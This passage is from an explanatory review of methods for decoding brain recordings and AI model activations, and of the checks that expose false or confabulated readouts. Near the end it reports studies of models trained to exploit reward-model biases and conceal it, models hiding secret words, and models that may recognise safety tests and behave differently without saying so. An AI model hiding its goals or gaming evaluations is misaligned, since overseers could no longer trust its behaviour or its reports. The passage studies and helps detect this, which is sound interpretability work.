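The best possible prediction is the point in the span closest to the true features. Finding it requires only the training and test pictures, so a researcher can check a set of pictures before scanning anyone. On Deeprecon, Otsuka and colleagues replaced iCNN's usual translator with ridge regression and compared its error with that of the best possible prediction. Even with perfect scans, at least 70 per cent of the error would have remained for natural photographs, and at least 40 per cent for artificial shapes.

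Sparse regression can avoid the restriction by choosing different voxels for each feature. Suppose voxel A follows feature 1, voxel B follows feature 2, and the training targets are (1, 1) and (2, 2). The two voxels always have equal values during training. Ridge regression with a very small penalty gives them equal weight, so it converts a new scan of (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). A translator that uses only A for feature 1 and only B for feature 2 gives the correct answer, (1, 0), which is outside the span of the training targets.

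However, these training data don't show which voxel belongs to which feature, so the translator would need luck or more varied examples. Sparse regression also couldn't have decoded the cross in the earlier example, because the cross feature was zero for every training picture.

Otsuka and colleagues' theory predicts a large benefit from sparse regression only when each feature depends on few voxels, the method finds most of those voxels, and the noise is moderate. On the real scans, which are very noisy, sparse regression reduced the error only modestly for VGG19 features and not at all for CLIP features. CLIP spreads information over many numbers, so each of its features may depend on too many voxels for selection to help. Researchers have observed similar collapse in nonlinear translators, so deep networks aren't an obvious solution either.

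Even a perfect translator can't recover what a picture looked like if the latent features leave that out. Shirakawa and colleagues tested this with a recovery check, giving each generator the target's true features instead of features decoded from the brain. iCNN produced close copies, while the caption-based methods produced pictures with the right subject but a different appearance. In Brain Diffuser, the features for the rough first image preserved the target well, and the loss came from the CLIP features and the diffusion model. The final pictures are therefore better described as illustrations of decoded meaning than as copies of what a person saw.

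### A disputed reconstruction of imagined pictures

These problems are harder to notice with mental imagery, because nobody can compare the reconstruction with the imagined picture. In 2024, Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima reported reconstructing arbitrary natural images that people had imagined. They used existing scans and extended iCNN with CLIP features and a random sampling step, which they described as Bayesian.

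Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, reanalysed the study using its released code and decoded features. The study's main figures showed reconstructions from only one of three participants, while the supplement contained visibly worse ones from the others. Reconstructions of pictures that the study hadn't shown were worse even for the featured participant. The algorithm gives a different picture each time it runs, and repeated runs didn't consistently match the published quality. This suggests that the published examples were unusually good, but it can't establish how anyone chose them.

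The main score was also an unreliable measure of visual resemblance, because it used the same kind of features that Koide-Majima's method optimises. The method adjusts a picture until its features match those decoded from the scan. When the reanalysis team made reconstructions from the decoded CLIP features alone, the pictures looked quite different from the targets but still scored about 75 per cent in pairwise identification with CLIP features. With pixel correlation, which the method doesn't optimise, they scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The 75 per cent is still some evidence that the scans carried information about the imagined picture, but not that the reconstructions looked like it.

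The sampling step had almost no effect. The algorithm first ran 1,000 steps of ordinary optimisation, then 500 sampling steps with very little randomness. The sampling changed pixels by an average of 4.9 on a scale of 0 to 255. The reanalysis team also tried removing the sampling step, the CLIP features or both, and no version was consistently best on similarity measures that the algorithm hadn't optimised.

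Kamitani and Shirakawa disclose that this reanalysis is a preprint under review and that they co-wrote it. Their group also developed iCNN, the method that Koide-Majima and colleagues said they had surpassed, so a check by a third group would be valuable. The findings about the released code are the easiest to verify.

There appears to be no published reply to the reanalysis, but Koide-Majima and colleagues answer some related questions from readers on an undated web page, *FAQ (English)*. They report 75.3 per cent identification for their method and 50.3 per cent for the original iCNN. They say they scored each method with the similarity measure it was based on to make the comparison fair, but this makes both scores circular and puts them on different scales. They also say they had prepared an evaluation by human raters but left it out, partly because raters vary and because no reviewer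 asked for it. Human ratings would have helped, since the disagreement is about whether the pictures look like their targets.

### Text from EEG and from noise

Language models can fill gaps as image generators do. Some researchers have tried to recover the text people were reading from EEG recordings, using a network that passes features of the EEG to a pretrained language model. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a well-known system of this kind by replacing the EEG with random numbers.

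They also examined teacher forcing, in which the software gives the language model the correct previous words before it predicts each new one. This is a normal way to train, but earlier studies had also used it during testing. A person who can't speak couldn't supply those words, so the test scores don't show how well the system would work in practice.

Jo and colleagues trained the system on either EEG or noise and tested each version on both. They repeated this with three language models, two of which appear below. The scores are BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence.

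| Trained on | Tested on | BART, teacher forcing | BART, no teacher forcing | T5, no teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 | 16.6 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 |

BART scored as well with noise as with EEG, and teacher forcing nearly tripled its score with either input. For one sentence from a film review, the EEG and noise versions produced identical text with teacher forcing. Without it, the EEG version produced the unrelated sentence "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946."

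T5 scored slightly higher when trained and tested on EEG, and did so again with a second combination of reading tasks. But the T5 version trained on noise also scored half a point higher on EEG than on noise, although it couldn't have learned anything about EEG, so differences of this size are weak evidence of decoding. The study shows that this system made little or no use of the EEG, but a better system might still find some information about the text in the EEG.

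According to *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025), Jo and colleagues later recommended that researchers test without teacher forcing, show that their system clearly beats noise, and report confidence intervals. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) still describes several representative systems as needing teacher forcing during testing to produce useful text.

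### Checks for a decoder with a generator

Each of the following checks targets a different part of the pipeline, so passing one doesn't make the others unnecessary.

| Check | What to do | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative input | Run the whole procedure on shuffled scans or noise | The generator or the selection produces the result |
| Held-out categories | Remove all training items in the test item's category | The translator only recognises familiar categories |
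| Identification against training items | Rank the true item among all training items | The prediction fits familiar items as well as the true one |
| Recovery from true features | Give the generator the target's own features | The features or the generator lose the content |
| No selection after the fact | Fix the number of outputs in advance, and show all of them or a random sample | The published examples are not typical |

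The uninformative input has to go through every step, including any choice of the best output, just as shuffled labels do in a permutation test. If the system learns from paired data, it also helps to train one version on noise, as Jo and colleagues did, to measure how well the generator does without useful input.

The choice of uninformative input also matters. Random noise may be so unlike a real scan that the decoder produces nonsense, which makes the real results look better than they should. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of imagery reconstruction, proposes a comparison within the same category. A researcher could do this by swapping scans between pictures of the same kind. Suppose reconstructions win 80 per cent of pairwise comparisons when the decoder gets the right scans and 72 per cent when it gets the swapped ones. Of the 30 points above chance,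 22 would come from information that the pictures in a category share, and only 8 from anything specific to the picture.

A decoder that fails the held-out test can still be useful if its users only need to know which of 40 familiar categories a person is seeing. It should output only the category, because a detailed picture suggests that much more was decoded from the brain. Zhang and colleagues also proposed a ten-item reporting checklist and applied it to ten studies. None of the studies reported every item in a form that a reader could fully check.

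## When a language model describes another model's activations

A verbalizer is a language model that describes the activations of another model, called the target. Verbalizers can fail in much the same way as EEG-to-text systems. They can produce a fluent, plausible description even when the activations contain little of what it describes. Researchers call the specific but unsupported statements in such a description confabulations.

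### Asking questions about an activation

Patchscopes, the simplest method, needs no training. The researcher runs the target model on a text, copies one token's activation, and inserts it into a prompt such as "The name of the city is" in a second copy of the same model, which completes the sentence. Studies usually repeat this at each layer and accept an answer if it appears in any output, so a 32-layer model allows 32 attempts.

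*LatentQA* instead trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. The researchers know the answer to each training question from the text that produced the activations. For instance, the text might include an instruction for an assistant to talk like a pirate, and the question might be about the assistant's tone.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers of this kind on about a million more varied examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the activations. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about properties such as sentiment, and 64,000 were questions about hidden instructions. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the researcher adds an activation v to each placeholder's vector h after rescaling v to the same length:

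h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation of (0, 10) rescaled to that length is (0, 5), and adding it to h gives (3, 9).

The question can suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the target model represented the user as a Russian speaker, an oracle might answer yes only because the question makes that plausible.

### Training on reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this problem by leaving out the question. Their method, developed at Anthropic, trains two language models together. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

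L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always predicting the average activation, h̄:

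FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If predicting the average gives an error of 0.8 and the autoencoder's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.75. Anthropic's autoencoders reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, or the verbalizer could copy the text that produced the activation. To encourage readable descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text. This stage alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They later tested for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

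Some descriptions quoted the text, but they couldn't reproduce all of it because they were under 500 tokens and the texts were longer. Even a short quotation can help a lot with reconstruction. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description. Its FVE was 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder that described activations from 12 consecutive tokens. An FVE in the range Anthropic reports is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a description contains anything beyond the nearby words.

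Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim in a description separately because a single reconstruction score can't show which claims are true.

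### What the input text already gives away

Before autoencoders appeared, researchers mostly tested verbalizers on questions with known answers. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether those tests required privileged information, which is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

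The experiment used six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency or the sport an athlete plays. The verbalizer received the target model's activations for a text that mentioned the country or athlete. For comparison, the same model answered the questions from the text itself, without any activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the verbalizer trained on LatentQA's data and the text-only model both averaged 0.64, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral 8B, the text-only model did best, averaging 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the LatentQA-trained verbalizer and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

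These results rule out using the benchmark as evidence of privileged information. The verbalizer must still have used the activations, at least to identify which country or athlete the question was about, because it never saw the text.

Li and colleagues then tested whether a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the text and answering from it. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations, and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama 3 model. When the text was reconstructed from the activations of all its tokens, the Llama model's scores on the six question types again averaged 0.64. With a single activation, the reconstructions were worse, and the answers matched Patchscopes on only about half of the question types.

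A verbalizer's output may therefore not reflect the target's knowledge, even if the verbalizer can't see the text. It could recover the text from the activations and then use its own knowledge. The experiment shows that this is possible, but not that verbalizers do it.

### People whom only one model has learned about

Li and colleagues tested whether a verbalizer reports the target model's knowledge or its own. They invented people, each with six attributes, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport, and trained models on biographies and interviews of these people. They then ran the target model on a prompt that named one of the people, and asked the verbalizer about that person's attributes.

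In one version, people's attributes fitted their names, so a model could guess a person's country from the name. The trained verbalizer got the country right 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy dropped to 3 per cent. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, so it was mostly guessing from the names.

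Another version used invented people with invented attributes. The table gives the range of scores across the six attributes, according to which model had learned the facts.

| Which model had learned the facts | Patchscopes | Verbalizer trained on LatentQA's data |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.18–0.47 | 0.15–0.33 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.24–0.50 | 0.12–0.45 |

The zeros in the first row show that these verbalizers cannot report all of the target's knowledge. But the test was hard because the verbalizer had to produce invented words it had never seen. The activations may also have contained little information about the attributes. A linear probe that Li and colleagues trained on similar data scored only 0.18 to 0.38, even with no more than ten possible answers per attribute.

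The last row is more worrying for anyone who relies on a verbalizer. The target had never encountered these people, so none of the facts could have come from it, and a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky, especially for Patchscopes, which gets one guess per layer. A correct and specific statement therefore doesn't prove that the target represented it.

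Scores were also no higher when both models had learned the facts than when only the verbalizer had. Averaged over the six attributes, Patchscopes scored 0.35 when both had learned them and 0.37 when only the verbalizer had, and the trained verbalizer scored 0.24 and 0.27. The comparison is rough because the test with both models used people held out from training, but there is no sign that the target model's knowledge helped.

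Li and colleagues tested only models of about 8 billion parameters, and mostly on question answering. They also didn't test activation oracles or natural language autoencoders.

### How often descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied confabulation by running an autoencoder that describes Claude Opus 4.6's activations on ordinary texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims about the text from each description and judged whether they were true. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about details such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, the description for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

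A toy example suggests why themes might be more reliable. Suppose an activation is (3, 2, 1). The first number represents Korean history and the second represents the mention of a king. The third is 1 for the king in the text and −1 for a different king.

| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The right king, but no Korean history | (0, 2, 1) | 9 |
| Korean history | (3, 0, 0) | 5 |
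| Korean history and the wrong king | (3, 2, −1) | 4 |
| Korean history and "a king" | (3, 2, 0) | 1 |

A description that leaves out the theme gives the largest error. Naming the wrong king gives a smaller error than not mentioning a king at all, so training can reward a false detail. A vague but true description would give an even smaller error.

The effects of deleting claims fit this explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Removing a false claim related to the text also worsened it more than removing an unrelated false one. These were noisy averages, so deleting a claim and measuring the error is only a weak test of whether that claim is true.

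They also checked whether claims in the description of a text's final token appeared in the descriptions of the tokens just before it. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, so the researchers advise looking for themes and repeated claims instead of trusting individual details. But repetition isn't independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer produces all the descriptions and neighbouring activations share much of their content.

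Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, compared descriptions from the autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models with the source text. The share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support was 76.3 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, 76.4 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, 83.1 per cent for Gemma 3 12B and 92.6 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three wrong names.

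These rates probably overstate how many claims are false, because a claim about what the model predicts will come next could be true of the activation even if the text so far doesn't support it. The descriptions were informative despite their errors. A judge model given only a description picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96.6 per cent of the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved in the three open models they trained. Lek's group reduced this increase by instead rewarding descriptions for helping to remove noise from a corrupted copy of the activation.

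Penalising false claims directly can make descriptions too vague to be useful, as happened when Bazzani and Mossing applied a penalty throughout training. Applying it only for a short final stage made the claims more accurate with much less loss of detail. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), training on conversations made an oracle's claims more specific and initially raised its hallucination score. A low rate of false claims is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of vagueness.

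All of these rates come from comparing descriptions with the text, so they don't measure how often a verbalizer is wrong about the target's thinking. If a description includes an invented quotation and a claim that the model suspects the user is Russian, a reader can catch the quotation by checking the text, but can't tell from the text whether the model had that suspicion. The error rate for claims about the model's thinking could be higher or lower than these rates.

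### Whether newer methods escape the criticism

Autoencoders may well do better than the methods Li and colleagues tested. An autoencoder's verbalizer gets no question that could help it guess, and it sees only one activation, so it has less material for reconstructing the whole text. Its training also rewards information that distinguishes one activation from another, whereas *LatentQA*'s training rewards correct answers to questions.

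The best evidence for the newer methods comes from target models that learned something the verbalizer didn't. Karvonen and colleagues made a version of Li's test that shuffled ordinary attributes, such as pizza, among invented people. They trained each oracle only on the original model's activations, then applied it to a copy that had learned the biographies. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without oracle training to about 14 per cent with it, while accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35 per cent.

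This is some evidence that oracles can read facts they never learned, although the open targets themselves could answer more than 80 per cent of such questions. Part of the gain might come from the oracle learning to give short, likely answers. Testing the same oracle on activations from the original model, which never learned about these people, would give a stricter baseline.

Other studies use models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Karvonen's oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internal states. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an oracle trained only on the original model recovered the exact word 93 per cent of the time when the fine-tuned model was giving hints, though the hints may have helped the oracle guess. When the prompt was unrelated to the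 secret word, recovery was weaker but still better than chance.

Autoencoders can pass this kind of test too. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers, without retraining, to 12 models with the secret words "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions contained the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, which removes much of what the two models have in common, including the prompt. They recovered the word for most of the models they tested.

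Anthropic's own audit provides weaker evidence that a description reflects what the activation contained at the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in the systems that score a model's answers. The model had learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Descriptions of its activations sometimes named the Oxford study, and an auditing agent that used them could find the root cause without access to the training data. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so its weights already contained the invented study, as in Li's test where both models had learned the facts. The descriptions are still useful to an auditor because the target's weights contained the study too.

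Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations could reveal things the model couldn't report from the text. The questions were about a blogger's age, when a book was written and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text itself. The autoencoder seems to have drawn out information that Qwen represented but didn't use when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the answers could be inferred without access to Qwen's activations.

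### When the secret is not planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a text-only comparison on behaviour nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. For many such cases, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcript, either alone or with a tool for reading Gemma's activations, and asked it to predict whether a proposed edit to the prompt would change the behaviour.

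The tools didn't help. Over 1,294 proposed edits, access to an activation oracle changed the AUROC by −0.005 and access to an autoencoder by −0.012, neither distinguishable from zero. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they included an explicit claim that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect.

The researchers suggest that planted secrets are easier to find because they put a concept in the activations that is absent from the prompt. An auditor can look for a word in the description that doesn't fit. When the cause is an ordinary feature of the prompt, nothing in the description stands out. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses formal definitions to reach a similar conclusion, that reading activations can beat reading the transcript only for secrets learned in fine-tuning.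 Its verbalizer started from the same base model as the target, so the results don't separate what the verbalizer knows from what the target knows.

*Would this change your answer?* also tested whether Anthropic's case studies needed an autoencoder. The researchers described four of the behaviours to older Claude models without giving the causes. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because of mismatched training data. For each behaviour, the reported cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. An autoencoder can still help by showing which guess is right, but these cases are weak evidence that it finds explanations nobody would have thought of.

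The activations may still contain the relevant information. The predictors could only read activations, not change them, and some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. Bazzani and Mossing had a similar difficulty when they asked whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Their autoencoder stopped improving on this question after the first 100 of 500 training steps. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

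The newer methods can report some content that only the target model has learned, so Li's results of zero don't apply to them. But most of these successes involve planted secrets, and there is little evidence yet that the methods beat a careful reading of the text in ordinary cases.

### Checks from image reconstruction

A verbalizer plays much the same role as the translator and generator in image reconstruction, so some of the same checks apply. One is to replace the input with an uninformative one. As with brain scans, a closely related replacement, here an activation from a similar text, is a fairer test than random numbers.

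Lek and colleagues ran a version of this test. They asked a judge model a question about a text and gave it the description of either that text or a similar one with a different answer. Before reconstruction training, the judge's probability for the correct answer was about 2 to 3 times as high with the right description as with the wrong one. After training, it was about 3 to 11 times as high. This shows that the descriptions contain information about the particular text and not just its topic. But the questions were about properties of the text, so the result isn't evidence of privileged information. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) swaps activations in a related method that ranks phrases instead of writing descriptions.

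Holding out a concept is harder with a verbalizer than with an image decoder. A researcher can remove every skiing picture from a translator's training set, but a verbalizer starts as a language model already trained on text about skiing. Tests with secret-word models hold out only the link between a model and its word, since every verbalizer has already been trained on text containing words like "moon". Li's use of invented people with invented attributes comes closer to a true held-out test. No one appears to have tested activation oracles or autoencoders this way, or to have run the reverse test on them, in which only the verbalizer is trained on the facts.

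The text-only baseline has no close counterpart in image reconstruction, where giving the decoder the picture would reveal the answer. It matters more for language models because an overseer usually has the text. Li and colleagues ran this baseline for the older methods, and *Would this change your answer?* reports it for oracles and autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably score highly on all five of their tests of how informative the descriptions are.

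Li and colleagues suggest testing cases where the target and the verbalizer would answer the same question differently. One could extend this by training two copies of a target on conflicting facts, such as that Maria's favourite food is pizza in copy A and sushi in copy B. The researcher gives both copies the same prompt, containing only her name, and asks the same verbalizer about each copy's activations. Across 100 such people, the verbalizer might give copy A's answer 30 times when reading copy A and 12 times when reading copy B. The text and the verbalizer are the same in both conditions, so the 12 answers measure guessing, and only the difference of 18 is evidence that the verbalizer read the answer from the activations.

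## Checking a decoder of inner speech or silent reasoning

Researchers who plant a fact in a model know what a correct readout should contain. Researchers who decode inner speech rarely have this advantage, because a person who says a word silently leaves no recording or text to compare with the decoder's output. Large studies of word decoding avoid the problem by having people read or listen to known words. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from 723 people doing this.

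A decoder's accuracy on silent content is easy to calculate when the experimenter tells a participant or a model what to think about, because the instruction provides a target to score against. That accuracy may not apply to spontaneous content, which comes up without an instruction and so has no such target.

### Silent words on request

In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* (2024), Wandelt, Bjånes and colleagues recorded from two people with paralysed limbs who could still speak. The electrodes were in a part of the parietal cortex involved in processing the sounds of words. On each trial, the participant saw or heard one of eight words, waited, said it silently, waited again and then said it aloud. Two of the words, "nifzig" and "bindip", were invented.

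In real time, the decoder identified 79 per cent of the first participant's silent words with 16 to 20 training trials per word. For the second participant it identified only 23 per cent, where chance is 12.5 per cent, and it was most accurate on "spoon" and "swimming". Fewer of the second participant's recorded neurons responded differently to different words.

To check whether the decoder was picking up small mouth movements, Wandelt and colleagues also recorded from the sensory cortex. Activity there rose when participants spoke aloud but not when they spoke silently. Decoding was also more accurate during silent speech than during the wait before it, so the decoder wasn't relying only on a trace of the cue. But the first participant's words could be decoded during that wait too, so a trace of the cue may have contributed to the score.

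A correct answer from the decoder also doesn't show how the participant was thinking of the word. In a separate test with four words, the first participant imagined either the sound of the word or its written form. The decoder worked with both, with accuracy as high as 94 per cent, where chance was 25 per cent. The evidence that this participant normally used sound is their own report.

Participants may also ignore the instruction. *Predicting the subjective intensity of imagined experiences* checked for this by decoding from brain activity on each trial whether a participant had been told to imagine seeing something, imagine hearing something, or rest. Decoding was well above chance across 43 participants. This makes it unlikely that most of them did nothing, but the brain might also respond differently to the instructions themselves.

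### How silent speech differs from attempted speech

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people who had lost intelligible speech through a stroke or ALS, a disease that destroys motor neurons. One, known as T17, could move only his eyes. Each had two to six 64-electrode arrays in the motor cortex, which controls movement.

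The participants tried to say seven short words aloud, mouthed them, listened to them and read them silently. They also said the words silently in three ways, by imagining either the movements of speech or one of two kinds of voice. In three participants, the words could be told apart in recordings from one small area with above-chance accuracy in all seven conditions (chance was 14.3 per cent). For participant T12, accuracy was 72.6 per cent when she imagined the movements and 97.9 per cent when she tried to speak. For T16, it was 92.1 per cent for words she heard and 80.0 per cent for words she tried to say. Decoding a word from these recordings therefore doesn't by itself show that the person was saying it silently.

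A given word produced similar patterns of activity in most conditions, but the patterns were weaker for silent speech. In participant T12, the differences in activity between words were about half as large when she imagined the movements of speaking as when she tried to speak.

Kunz and colleagues then looked for something that separated silent from attempted speech. They mixed the two kinds of trial at random, because neurons' firing rates drift over time and could have made separate blocks look different. In all four participants, including T17, average activity differed between silent and attempted speech along what the researchers call a motor-intent dimension:

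v = (average for attempted speech − average for silent speech) / length of that difference

Suppose a recording consists of two numbers, and two words give (5, 4) and (5, −4) in attempted speech but (1, 2) and (1, −2) in silent speech. The averages, (5, 0) and (1, 0), differ only in the first number, so that number is the motor-intent dimension. Removing it leaves 4 and −4 for attempted speech, and 2 and −2 for silent speech. The sign still identifies the word, but only the size now distinguishes attempted from silent speech. In the real recordings, removing this dimension barely affected how well a decoder identified words, but made it much worse at telling silent from attempted speech.

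### Silent sentences and imagined stories

Three of the participants also used a system that decoded silent sentences in real time. A neural network estimated the probability of each of 39 speech sounds every 80 milliseconds, and a language model turned these estimates into words. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14, 24 and 33 per cent. With 125,000 words, the rates ranged from 26 to 54 per cent over three sessions with two of the participants.

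The best of these results corresponds to an accuracy of 74 per cent, but the word error rate also counts extra words as errors, so a decoder that outputs the correct sentence five times has an error rate of 400 per cent. The large-vocabulary results are based on only 15 to 29 sentences per session.

A language model can produce plausible sentences on its own, as the EEG-to-text systems did. Kunz and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the decoded sentences so that they no longer matched their targets. Error rates became much higher, which wouldn't have happened if the output had been unrelated to what participants were asked to say.

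This comparison doesn't rule out silent reading, because the target sentence appeared on the screen during the task and the same part of the brain represents words people read. A stricter test would remove the sentence before the participant starts, as Kunz and colleagues did with the seven words.

Tang, LeBel and colleagues decoded language from fMRI scans, without surgery (*Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, 2023). Three people each spent at least 16 hours in the scanner listening to podcasts and other stories (Science News Explores, *Neuroscientists use brain scans to decode people's thoughts*). The language model GPT-1 proposed likely next words, and the decoder kept those whose predicted brain activity best matched the scan (Scientific American, *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*).

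Participants then imagined telling one-minute stories. Decoding was less accurate than for stories they heard, but NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* reports that the researchers could identify which of five stories a person was imagining. Guessing would be right one time in five, and a decoder can pick the right story while getting most of the words wrong. Andy Matuschak's notes on the preprint give word error rates of 92 to 94 per cent, though he points out that this measure is misleading for a decoder meant to recover the gist.

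Tang and colleagues also found that the decoder needed the participant's cooperation in training and in use. A poor result on an imagined story is therefore hard to interpret, since the decoder may have failed or the participant may have been thinking about something else.

### Inner speech that nobody requested

Kunz and colleagues looked for spontaneous inner speech by giving participants tasks in which people often talk to themselves. In one task, participant T12 memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers didn't suggest a way to remember them. A decoder could identify the direction of each arrow with above-chance accuracy from her neural activity just before she moved.

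The decoder probably wasn't detecting her response to the arrows or her plan to move her hand, because it couldn't identify an arrow's direction when she had only one to remember, although she saw the same symbols and made the same movements. It also failed when she had to copy a three-line drawing from memory, which people can do without words.

The researchers then told T12 to memorise arrows either in words or as an image. Her recall was perfect with both strategies, but decoding was better at all three positions when she used words. A decoder trained on her attempts to say the directions also worked above chance while she was memorising them in words. These results make silent speech the most likely explanation for the results of the original task. The evidence from T16 was weaker because only the first direction could be decoded, and only after the signal to move.

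In another task, T15 and T16 counted the shapes of a particular colour in a grid of 100, with between 10 and 20 to count. The decoder could output only number words, and its language model didn't use the order of numbers, so it couldn't produce a rising count by itself. The decoded numbers rose by an average of 0.48 per word for T15 and 0.33 for T16, whereas a perfect record of counting up from one would rise by 1. When the researchers applied the same analysis to silent sentences, the numbers didn't rise.

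When the decoder could choose from its full vocabulary, it produced an average of only 0.45 number words per trial for T15 and 2.0 for T16, although each trial had at least ten shapes to count. The counting task is therefore good evidence that private speech affects the recordings, but it doesn't show that a decoder can transcribe that speech.

Kunz and colleagues also asked participants for freer thoughts, such as a favourite film quotation. In response to these verbal prompts, the decoder produced an average of 22.3 words for T15 and 9.3 for T16. When participants had to clear their minds, it still produced an average of 5.8 and 4.6 words. The output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers didn't publish it, partly for privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it represented what participants were thinking.

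To keep private speech out of the output, the decoder stayed locked until the user silently said a password, "chittychittybangbang". Participant T12 silently said 40 sentences with the password and the same 40 without it, and the system correctly unlocked or stayed locked on 79 of the 80 trials (98.75 per cent). The sentences were prompted, so the correct response was known, but the test is less informative about how often spontaneous thoughts would unlock the system. Even with no false unlocking in 40 trials, the true rate could be as high as 7 per cent.

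### Whether a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. A model sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but it might also recognise one without mentioning it. A developer knows which prompts are tests but not which ones the model recognised as tests.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder, which describes activations in words, to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested but didn't write so. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and had another model grade the descriptions. If any of the 50 indicated that Opus thought it was being tested, the transcript counted as aware. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. This shows that the grader interpreted the descriptions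 as people would, but not that the descriptions were true.

The researchers couldn't check the descriptions directly, so they tested whether the measure changed as expected when they made Opus more or less likely to suspect a test. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, used a similar approach with inner speech. Nobody can measure the loudness of an imagined voice, so they asked eight people to silently repeat syllables in a soft or loud imagined voice, and found more activity in speech areas when the voice was louder.

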